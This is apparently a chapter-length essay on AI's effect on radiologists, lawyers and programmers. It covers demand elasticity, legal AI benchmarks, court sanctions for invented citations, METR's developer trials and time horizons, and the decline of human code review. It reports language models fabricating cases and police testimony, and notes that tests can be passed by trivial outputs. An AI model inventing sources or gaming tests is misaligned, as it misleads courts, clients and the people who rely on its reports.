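Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks they could already replace "a great deal" of radiologists if the rules allowed it. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, a reply from an AI vendor, argues that doing so would shift the risk to patients. The Swedish results make Katz's view more plausible for routine mammograms than for the rest of radiology. The rules partly reflect that difference, since developers have not yet produced the evidence that regulators require for most scans.

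### When cheaper scans create work

Radiology departments already had one large rise in productivity when they replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Nobody laid off radiologists, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. Doctors began ordering whole-body CT scans for injuries that would not have justified them before.

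The calculation used earlier for accountants also applies to scans. Suppose AI takes over a share $s$ of the labour in each scan, the machines cost almost nothing, and the price falls in line with labour cost. If $\varepsilon$ is again the price elasticity of demand, employment changes by the factor

$$\frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}}} = (1-s)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

| Share of labour that AI takes over | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1.5$ |
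|---|---|---|
| 36%, the reading share in the 2012 study | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| 100% | No labour needed | No labour needed |

The formula no longer applies when $s = 1$, because extra demand can't raise employment once machines do all the work. If demand is elastic, employment can keep rising as machines take over more of the work and then collapse when they take over the last of it, so a decade of growing employment doesn't rule out a collapse. In practice, demand would probably become less elastic long before employment tripled, because people need only a limited number of scans.

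Insured medicine fits the formula poorly. Patients rarely pay the full price of a scan, and a doctor usually decides whether they need one. Medicare sets its fees by regulation, so lower labour costs may increase a hospital's profit without making scans cheaper. When departments went digital, waiting times fell most visibly. The median time to report an X-ray for patients sent home from emergency departments dropped from 76 hours to 38, which made it more useful to order one. Demand also grows for reasons unrelated to price, such as an ageing population. When demand rises, the limited number of training positions keeps employment from growing quickly, so pay rises instead.

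### Was Hinton wrong or early?

Smith (2025), in *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*, thinks Hinton may be right someday but was wrong as of 2025, because AI developers know their models well but radiologists' work poorly. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had meant only image analysis. His ten-year forecast was too short even for that. Machines match or beat radiologists at finding some conditions, and general models are almost as accurate as radiologists on one set of hard cases. But none of the tests above involved a system that could take whatever scans came in and read them better than a radiologist.

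The case that Hinton was early rests on the speed of improvement, such as the jump from 30% to 51% in two months. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares medical AI to self-driving cars in 2010, which needed more people to run them than an ordinary car did. Driving looked safe from automation for years before Waymo's taxis became common. In 2023 Hinton allowed another 10 or 15 years for machines to equal radiologists. The trainee in The New Republic complains that people can always update a failed prediction. The new prediction does at least have a deadline, between 2033 and 2038, unlike the extended claim with its "eventually."

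The advice to stop training radiologists was plainly bad for people choosing a career in 2016, and for patients now waiting for results. The same advice is harder to judge for someone who starts training in 2026 and expects to work until 2060.

Gans thinks that if AI hasn't displaced radiologists, whose jobs were so obviously at risk, we should worry less about other jobs. He compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, which may die for many reasons but whose survival means the air is safe. But radiologists have special protections. The law requires a doctor to make the final reading before public insurance will pay, malpractice insurers want a doctor's signature, and a limited number of training positions keeps competitors out. Most translators have none of these protections, and their rates fell while radiologists' pay rose.

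Problems unrelated to licensing also slowed AI in radiology. Models lost accuracy when they were used in a new hospital, and doctors missed cancers because they trusted software that was usually right. A company that brings AI into an unlicensed occupation can expect both problems, but it will be freer to tolerate the errors if the savings are large enough.

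## Lawyers

Lawyers share some protections with radiologists, including licensing and rules that reserve certain acts for them. But they work mostly with text, which gives language models more to learn from. Their work falls into six kinds, which differ in how soon anyone can tell whether the result was right.

| Kind of work | How someone finds out whether it was right |
|---|---|
| Reviewing documents for a lawsuit | A second lawyer rereads a sample |
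| Researching the law | A reader can look up each source, but may not notice a missing one |
| Drafting contracts and briefs | Some faults show on reading, others only in a dispute years later |
| Negotiating | Rarely, because the other side hides how far it would have gone |
| Arguing in court | The court rules, but the facts may have decided the case |
| Giving advice that someone answers for | Often never, because nobody sees what the other choice would have led to |

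Frank Levy, who helped devise the model of routine tasks, and Dana Remus studied the bills of large and medium-sized law firms. According to Markovic's 2019 article *Rise of the Robot Lawyers?*, they found that lawyers spent most of their time on strategy, advice, investigating facts, negotiation and court appearances, and little on document review.

### Software that learned from lawyers' decisions

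In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over the relevant documents it holds, which may mean searching millions of emails. Firms used to search by keyword or hire temporary lawyers to read them. In David Blair and M. E. Maron's 1985 study of keyword search, lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents when they had found about 20%.

Predictive coding, which an American federal court first approved in 2012, learns from lawyers' decisions about relevance. Lawyers mark a set of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software gives each word a weight that fits their marks. In a simple version, it estimates the chance that a new document is relevant as

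$$P(\text{relevant}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

where $x_j$ measures how prominent word $j$ is in the document, $w_j$ is the word's weight and $b$ is a constant. Lawyers then read the documents with the highest scores, and their decisions improve the weights. They stop when few relevant documents turn up.

Lawyers can check the result in a day or so. Suppose they have found 27,000 relevant documents and set aside 900,000 unread. They read a random 3,000 of the unread documents and find 10 relevant ones, which suggests that about 3,000 relevant documents remain in the unread pile. By that estimate, the review has found about 90% of the relevant documents (27,000 out of 30,000).

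In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared software-assisted document review with manual review. The software-assisted teams found 77% of the relevant documents while reading only about 2% of the collection, and the manual reviewers found 59%. The software-assisted teams were among the strongest entrants in a research contest, so ordinary users probably did less well.

Markovic calculates that the United States had about 227,000 more employed lawyers and 116,000 more paralegals in 2017 than in 2000. Legal secretaries and other support staff lost about 42,000 jobs between 2008 and 2017. The totals leave out partners and the self-employed, and they may not show losses among temporary lawyers, who were already doing much of the review for low pay. Some of the saved time went into new work, such as arguing with the other side about how to run the software.

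Markovic also argued that most legal tasks were too abstract for deep learning. That argument has aged much worse than his job figures.

### AI against lawyers

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, is the most detailed comparison of lawyers and AI on legal research. Law firms supplied 200 questions on American law, along with model answers. Four AI products answered the questions, as did lawyers from one firm, who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the anonymous answers, giving 50% of the marks for accuracy, 40% for the sources cited and 10% for presentation. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

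ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the average for the three products built for lawyers. The specialized products scored six points higher on sources, probably because they could search legal databases. This supports Sutton's argument, since the general system fell behind only where it lacked access to data.

The lawyers still did better on four of the ten question types, especially where a question needed context or a judgement that combined several sources. They may have lost marks for brevity, because a short answer can omit points in the reference answer that a client wouldn't need. Vendors could withdraw their products before the results were published, which may have biased the published results in favour of AI.

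Results for other tasks are similar. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) describes an earlier test in which four products often matched or beat lawyers across seven tasks. Lawyers still did better at redlining, or marking changes to a contract. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a study that compared AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers at drafting contracts. When the researchers asked what would make people use AI more, the most common answer was output that is easier to verify (35%).

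Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports an experiment in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions that contract-law students might ask, then compared anonymous pairs of answers. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues'. These results may not extend to advising clients, who often leave out important facts that students' questions include.

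These results depend on graders, and lawyers grade inconsistently. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, includes a study of answers written at three levels of quality. When attorneys compared two answers at a time, their rankings closely matched the intended levels, with a correlation of .91. The correlation was only .15 when they scored answers against rubrics. For a language model, it was .38 with pairs and .20 with rubrics. If this pattern holds more widely, training a model against legal rubrics will miss much of what lawyers recognize as good work.

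AI graders can be too lenient as well as inconsistent. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. A GPT-4o grader inflated their marks and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the examining committee had found.

### Lawyers who use AI

The main trials of people working with AI have used law students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but only slightly and inconsistently better. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 trial with 127 students, tested newer tools on six tasks, such as writing a memo and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks unaided, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent, which retrieves legal sources before it answers (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Quality improved as well, on four of the six tasks.

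The form of AI help also matters. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) found that AI-highlighted passages cut the time students spent on legal complaints by 30%, but AI summaries made no difference.

A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota had about 100 students combine legal sources, apply them to a client's problem and revise a memo. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that AI improved work on the sources by 50% to 70%. The students who had used AI also did better at applying the sources, when nobody could use it. Then everyone revised with AI, and weak drafts tended to improve while some strong ones got worse. A student with a strong draft has more to lose by accepting a change. Clinicians had the opposite problem when they overrode good advice from a formula.

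### Invented citations

Legal citations have such a regular form that a language model can easily produce one for a case that never existed. The researcher Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with invented material. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the list had 2,203 entries by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of them, somebody had cited a real source for a claim it doesn't support.

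People without lawyers account for most of the American entries, but the number involving lawyers has grown. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, counted 4 involving American lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026. Nobody knows how many filings used AI, so these counts can't be converted into error rates. Judges have also become more alert, so they may be catching more of the errors.

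The median payment in American lawyers' cases was $3,000, and the largest exceeded $110,000. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes one case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. Some lawyers have also been barred from appearing before a court for six months, but the number of cases has kept growing despite the sanctions.

Newer models have helped, though progress has been uneven. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model. About 25% of citations were false with early models, 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If a brief has $n$ citations and each is false with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false citation is

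$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lowest error rate, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Even at an error rate of one in a thousand, one such brief in 50 would contain a false citation.

Access to a search tool now seems to matter more than the model's generation for avoiding invented citations. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law in November 2026. The best almost never invented a section of a statute, even when answering from memory. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented almost no sections or none, but small models that rarely used the tool invented up to 24% of the sections they cited.

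Measured rates also depend on the list of real laws researchers check against. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), the rate for identical text fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1% after researchers rebuilt the list, which had been incomplete. Earlier figures from automatic checks may therefore be too high. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by checking against Westlaw, a commercial legal database.

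A model with access to search can still cite a real case wrongly. Demir showed models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings the court had cited. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right answer with "none of these". Six language models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these. Most of the models were cheap and ran on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better.

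AI can also check citations. Liu and colleagues planted errors in briefs, and a GPT-5 agent caught 84% of them. Its overall score implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. That share would be even lower in ordinary briefs, because false citations are rarer there than in the test, where they made up about a quarter of the total.

### Why a lawyer stays in the process

American states prohibit the unauthorized practice of law, which generally means giving legal advice on a particular person's situation without a licence. An unlicensed company may still sell blank forms and general information. In 2023 the founder of DoNotPay, an app marketed as a robot lawyer, planned to use AI to tell a defendant in traffic court what to argue. He dropped the plan after bar officials warned that he could be prosecuted. The Federal Trade Commission later made the company pay $193,000 over claims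 it had never tested.

Confidentiality is another reason to involve a lawyer. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association told lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from its users. A client who consults a chatbot alone may have less protection. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in United States v. Heppner that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, so prosecutors could use them.

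Lawyers can also be sued for malpractice or professionally disciplined for bad work, including work they delegate. Markovic contrasts this with DoNotPay, whose users had to agree to compensate the company if their own misconduct led to claims against it. As in radiology, a software company could accept the liability itself.

More fundamentally, Markovic argues that clients often don't know what they want, and that a good lawyer tells some of them to stop. DoNotPay would help any user claim that a medical emergency had forced them to park illegally. A developer could change this by making the app ask for evidence. But *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns of a related problem that is harder to fix. People without lawyers often misunderstand the law, and a model may base its answer on their mistake.

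### Utah, Arizona and England

Utah's Supreme Court opened a "sandbox" in 2020, in which companies owned by non-lawyers, and some services without lawyers, could operate under supervision. The programme shrank from 39 participants to 11 after the court tightened its entry rules. Arizona abolished its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms in 2021. Researchers at Stanford counted 136 firms with non-lawyer owners there in April 2025, up from 19 in 2022.

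The reforms led to more investment than automation. Many of the Arizona firms handle injury claims in bulk, and the accounting firm KPMG opened a law firm there, but lawyers still do the legal work. Utah recorded few complaints of harm, but this is only mildly reassuring because clients often can't tell when advice is bad.

England went further in May 2025, when its solicitors' regulator authorized Garfield, a firm that uses AI to pursue unpaid debts in the small claims court. The client approves each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors are responsible for its work. Garfield charges £2 for a first letter and takes on debts that few solicitors would find worth chasing.

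### Junior lawyers

Firms give new graduates research and first drafts, the legal work AI does best. The National Association for Law Placement nevertheless found that 93.4% of 2024 graduates had jobs ten months after graduating, the highest rate it had recorded. Large firms recruit about two years before graduation, so most of their hiring decisions came before the tools that beat lawyers in the tests above.

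A fall in junior hiring could have causes other than automation. In Texas, the median income of lawyers with up to two years' experience dropped by about $25,000 between 2005 and 2011, then recovered. Markovic blames the recession, during which clients refused to pay for junior lawyers.

Hourly billing gives firms a reason to be slow. At $400 an hour, a memo that takes ten hours brings in $4,000, and one that takes five hours with AI brings in $2,000. Opinion 512 forbids a lawyer who bills by the hour from charging for the hours saved. With a fixed fee of $3,000, the firm would gain from the faster method. The Thomson Reuters Institute reported in early 2026 that about 90% of spending on American law firms was still billed by the hour, and that firms had raised their rates by about 7% in a year.

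So far, the job cuts that law firms attribute to AI have mainly affected staff other than lawyers. Clifford Chance cut about a tenth of its London business-services staff in late 2025, and Baker McKenzie announced in February 2026 that it would cut several hundred similar jobs worldwide. Both cited AI as one reason. Support staff also lost jobs in the earlier wave of automation, while the number of lawyers grew.

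### Must judges be human?

People who say that judges must be human may mean either that machines would decide cases badly or that a machine has no right to decide them. More computation could resolve only the first objection.

The evidence on quality is mixed. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to American federal judges. The versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent favoured him. Sympathy swayed the judges and precedent hardly did, while the opposite was true of GPT-4o. Whether that makes GPT-4o the better judge depends on how much one values applying rules over showing mercy.

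More computation should help a machine read a long record, find precedents and treat like cases alike. It helps less where lawyers disagree about the right answer. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), lawyers predicted a hidden contract term correctly nearly 60% of the time, but their predictions could be checked against the contract. When a supreme court splits five to four, a model can learn how the majority voted, but no record shows which side was right. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that his own court's rulings counted as right only because no higher court could reverse them.

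The authority to decide legal disputes comes from law and consent. The US Constitution gives federal judicial power to judges whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. A legislature or a constitutional amendment could change that, but a more accurate model would not. In private disputes, the parties can agree to give AI a larger role. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that need no hearing, though a human arbitrator reviews and signs each award.

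There are good reasons to withhold authority even from an accurate machine. Voters or legislators can remove a bad judge, and an appeal court can correct one judge without affecting the others. If one company's model decided every case, an update could change the law everywhere at once without a vote.

Requiring a human signature protects people only if the human does the judging. Charlotin's list includes a Québec arbitrator's award that a court annulled in April 2026 because the award relied on sources that didn't exist. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order that cited invented cases. Those errors were easy to find once somebody looked. As machine drafts get better, judges will find fewer reasons to look closely, and the model may make more of the decisions that are formally theirs.

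## Programmers

Programmers need no licence to write or sell software, and outside a few fields such as aviation and medical devices, hardly any rules require a person to do part of the work. Narayanan said in his July 2026 keynote that he had been writing essays about how lawyers or journalists should adapt to AI, while software engineers and AI researchers were facing the question first.

### Why AI reached software early

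Programmers publish both their finished work and the steps that led to it, while lawyers and doctors mostly publish only the finished work. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, millions of public projects include a history of every change, often with the bug report that prompted it and the argument over whether to accept it. A model can learn from these records what mistakes look like and how people fixed them.

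Programmers also write tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. For an online shop, a test might check that a 10% discount on a £120 order gives £108. AI developers can turn an old bug fix into a training exercise by rewinding the project to just before the fix, giving the model the bug report, and checking the model's code with the tests that the original fix made pass. The tests score each attempt within minutes, so reinforcement learning can use thousands of such exercises without an expert to grade them. When Epoch AI looked for signs that AI progress had sped up, it found them mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check whether an answer is right. But tests check only what somebody thought of, so a function that returns £108 for every order would pass the test above.

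The people who build AI models are also programmers, so they notice a model's coding mistakes in their own work the same day, whereas they would need a lawyer to notice a bad contract clause. A model that codes well also speeds up their research. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached this goal.

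### "It's called code"

In 1986 Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* that the hard part of building software was "the specification, design, and testing of this conceptual construct". He thought translating the design into a programming language was easier, so automating that step would help only a little. A 2016 strip by the web comic CommitStrip made a similar point in a joke that programmers still repeat. One character hopes that a comprehensive and precise specification will someday be enough to produce a program, and a programmer replies that the industry already has a term for such a specification: "it's called code". In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, about 70% of professional developers did not see AI as a threat to their job.

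By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents' computing bills reach $23,000 a day for some researchers. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model.

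The comic was wrong that specifications have to be comprehensive, because a model fills in what a request leaves out, as a human programmer does. Brooks was right that writing code was the easier part to automate, but he greatly underestimated the effects of automating it.

### METR's trials with developers

The best-known evidence against AI coding tools came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

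The result is now history, because it concerned the tools of early 2025 and people who already knew their code extremely well. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published these estimates the following February:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
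| Original developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. By then many developers refused to do half of their work without AI, so the keenest users stayed out of the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. If AI speeds up half of a developer's tasks by 10% and the other half by 90%, and the developer submits only the first half, the trial will show a speed-up of 10%. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the table's estimates, but the trial cannot show how much larger.

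Surveys are easier to run than trials but less reliable. In a May 2026 survey by METR, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR was sceptical that the gain was so large, with good reason given the results of its first trial.

By November METR had given up on finding people willing to work without AI and compared two models instead. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours to make the same training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, but giving everyone the same task prevents participants from withholding tasks that suit AI best.

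### Time horizons

METR is better known for testing models on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

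When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

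A model with a 27-hour horizon completes only about half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, so its work on them can't be trusted without checking. If $\beta = 1$, it would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 16 minutes. A company can benefit from using the model on 27-hour tasks if it can cheaply detect failures and try again. Otherwise it has to plan around the shorter horizons.

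The horizons are also imprecise. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded as a task's exact length, although some tasks have few successful attempts and the lengths of others are only guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis. Choices in the analysis matter more as fewer tasks remain that are hard for the models. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

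Multiplying the length of a task by a given factor doesn't always raise its difficulty by the same amount. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

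Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, struggled to forecast the trend. In January 2026 her median guess for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her original guess, though it had changed the tasks in between.

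The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart covers only programming and AI research and doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace. Horizons measured on software also fail to predict how well models do on varied freelance projects, and they may overstate what models can do in ordinary software work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these horizons with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, Naam's figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work, 33 times shorter than METR's trend would suggest for the same model. Naam inferred the METR figures from another index, not from direct tests, and some of the tasks people gave the agents may have been impossible. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

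AI may still have a large effect on the laboratories' output. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings of a METR team that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

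### More code, few more releases

Two studies from 2026 measured what happens when whole groups of programmers use AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. Developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

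The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller changes. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output hardly changed when the order came, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further as the developer used it more. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and it's impossible to tell from the data how much of it came from AI. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it set no limit on what developers could spend on the tools.

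In a study MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A rule from computer engineering known as Amdahl's law shows how such a gap can arise. If coding takes up a share $w$ of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding $k$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by the factor

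$$S = \frac{1}{(1-w) + w/k}$$

A 180% rise in coding means $k = 2.8$. If coding was 36% of the work, releases would rise by about 30%, and even instant coding could raise them by no more than 56%. Other explanations are possible. For example, some of the extra code may have gone into experiments that nobody meant to release. But if the rule explains most of the gap, faster coding alone will soon stop helping, and further gains will depend on whether AI can do the other 64% of the work.

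### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed evidence on jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Software development was among the most exposed. For each age group they modelled the number of workers $y$ at firm $f$ in exposure group $q$ in month $t$:

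$$\log \operatorname{E}[y_{fqt}] = a_{fq} + b_{ft} + g_{qt}$$

The term $a_{fq}$ accounts for a firm's usual mix of jobs, and $b_{ft}$ accounts for anything that affects all of a firm's jobs in a given month, such as a bad quarter. The term $g_{qt}$ then shows whether exposed jobs grew or shrank relative to the least exposed jobs at the same firms.

After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. A November 2025 update raised the estimate to 16%. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to augment their own work. Pay hardly changed.

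Critics have other explanations for the fall in software jobs. Technology companies hired far too many people during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and a tax change that took effect that year made companies spread their deductions for software development over five years. Software job postings on Indeed had also peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The model's firm term controls for a shock that hits all of a firm's jobs equally, but not for one that leads a firm to cut its programmers and keep its receptionists. The Stanford economists reply that the pattern remains when they exclude technology companies and computing occupations. The slump in technology is therefore a poor explanation of the whole result, though it may explain much of the fall among programmers.

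The timing is harder to explain. If AI was slowing experienced developers down in early 2025, it can hardly have replaced many beginners in 2023. But beginners do simpler tasks, and He and colleagues cite controlled experiments from those years in which AI made developers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks. Employers may also have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

The newest figures cover all white-collar workers. In November 2026 Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which produced the estimate, attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and name AI as a possible cause. Reduced hiring hurts young workers most, so the finding fits the Stanford study, but it doesn't show what caused the gap. AI has probably reduced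 hiring more in programming than in other fields, but the other causes were probably strongest there too.

### What programmers do instead

Programmers now spend more of their time specifying what to build, reviewing what AI agents produce, fitting it into existing systems and taking responsibility for the result. Of these tasks, AI has advanced furthest in reviewing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI programs reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. People also looked less closely, commenting on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%.

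These numbers come from the company's own logs, so they are better evidence than a survey. Surveys suggest the practice is widespread, though. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a change, 39% to 46% had it draft comments that a person then checked, and 13% to 23% let it comment on its own.

In public projects, review depends heavily on who submits the change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with a trace of AI, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The rate was below 30% for contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", though it had been only about 50%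 for them before coding agents existed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most changes people made with AI without explicitly reviewing them. Newcomers' AI-assisted changes got through faster and with less scrutiny than core members', the opposite of the pattern for changes people wrote without AI.

Nobody yet knows whether AI reviewers are good enough. In the study by He and colleagues, developers did not reverse a larger share of changes after AI took over much of the reviewing. But this measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to modify in three years.

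Fitting new code into an old system is harder for AI. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Newer codebases also use more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. The length of a job is a smaller obstacle. Agents in METR's MirrorCode test completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. By contrast, Udinmwen reported in November that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's trained models.

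People still do most of the work of specifying what to build when the goal is open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing evaluations is a demanding kind of specification, though, and a model can already turn a shop owner's request for a booking page into a sensible plan.

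When a system fails, somebody has to decide whether to switch it off and then explain the failure to customers. A company can't dismiss or sue its coding agent, so a person or the company itself still has to answer for its work. But no outside rule requires that person to have read the code. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the software company began to let some changes through after an AI review, without a person's approval. It needed only to change its own policy to do this, whereas an American hospital that let AI make the final reading of a Medicare patient's scan would lose its fee.

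## Surgeons and nurses

Surgeons and nurses work with their hands on patients who bleed, move and get frightened, and machines have made much less progress with that kind of work than with programming.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, while engineers struggled to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution. Sight and movement feel effortless to us because animals have been evolving these skills for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have reasoned abstractly for perhaps a hundred thousand years and still find it hard. So the difficulty people have with a task is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

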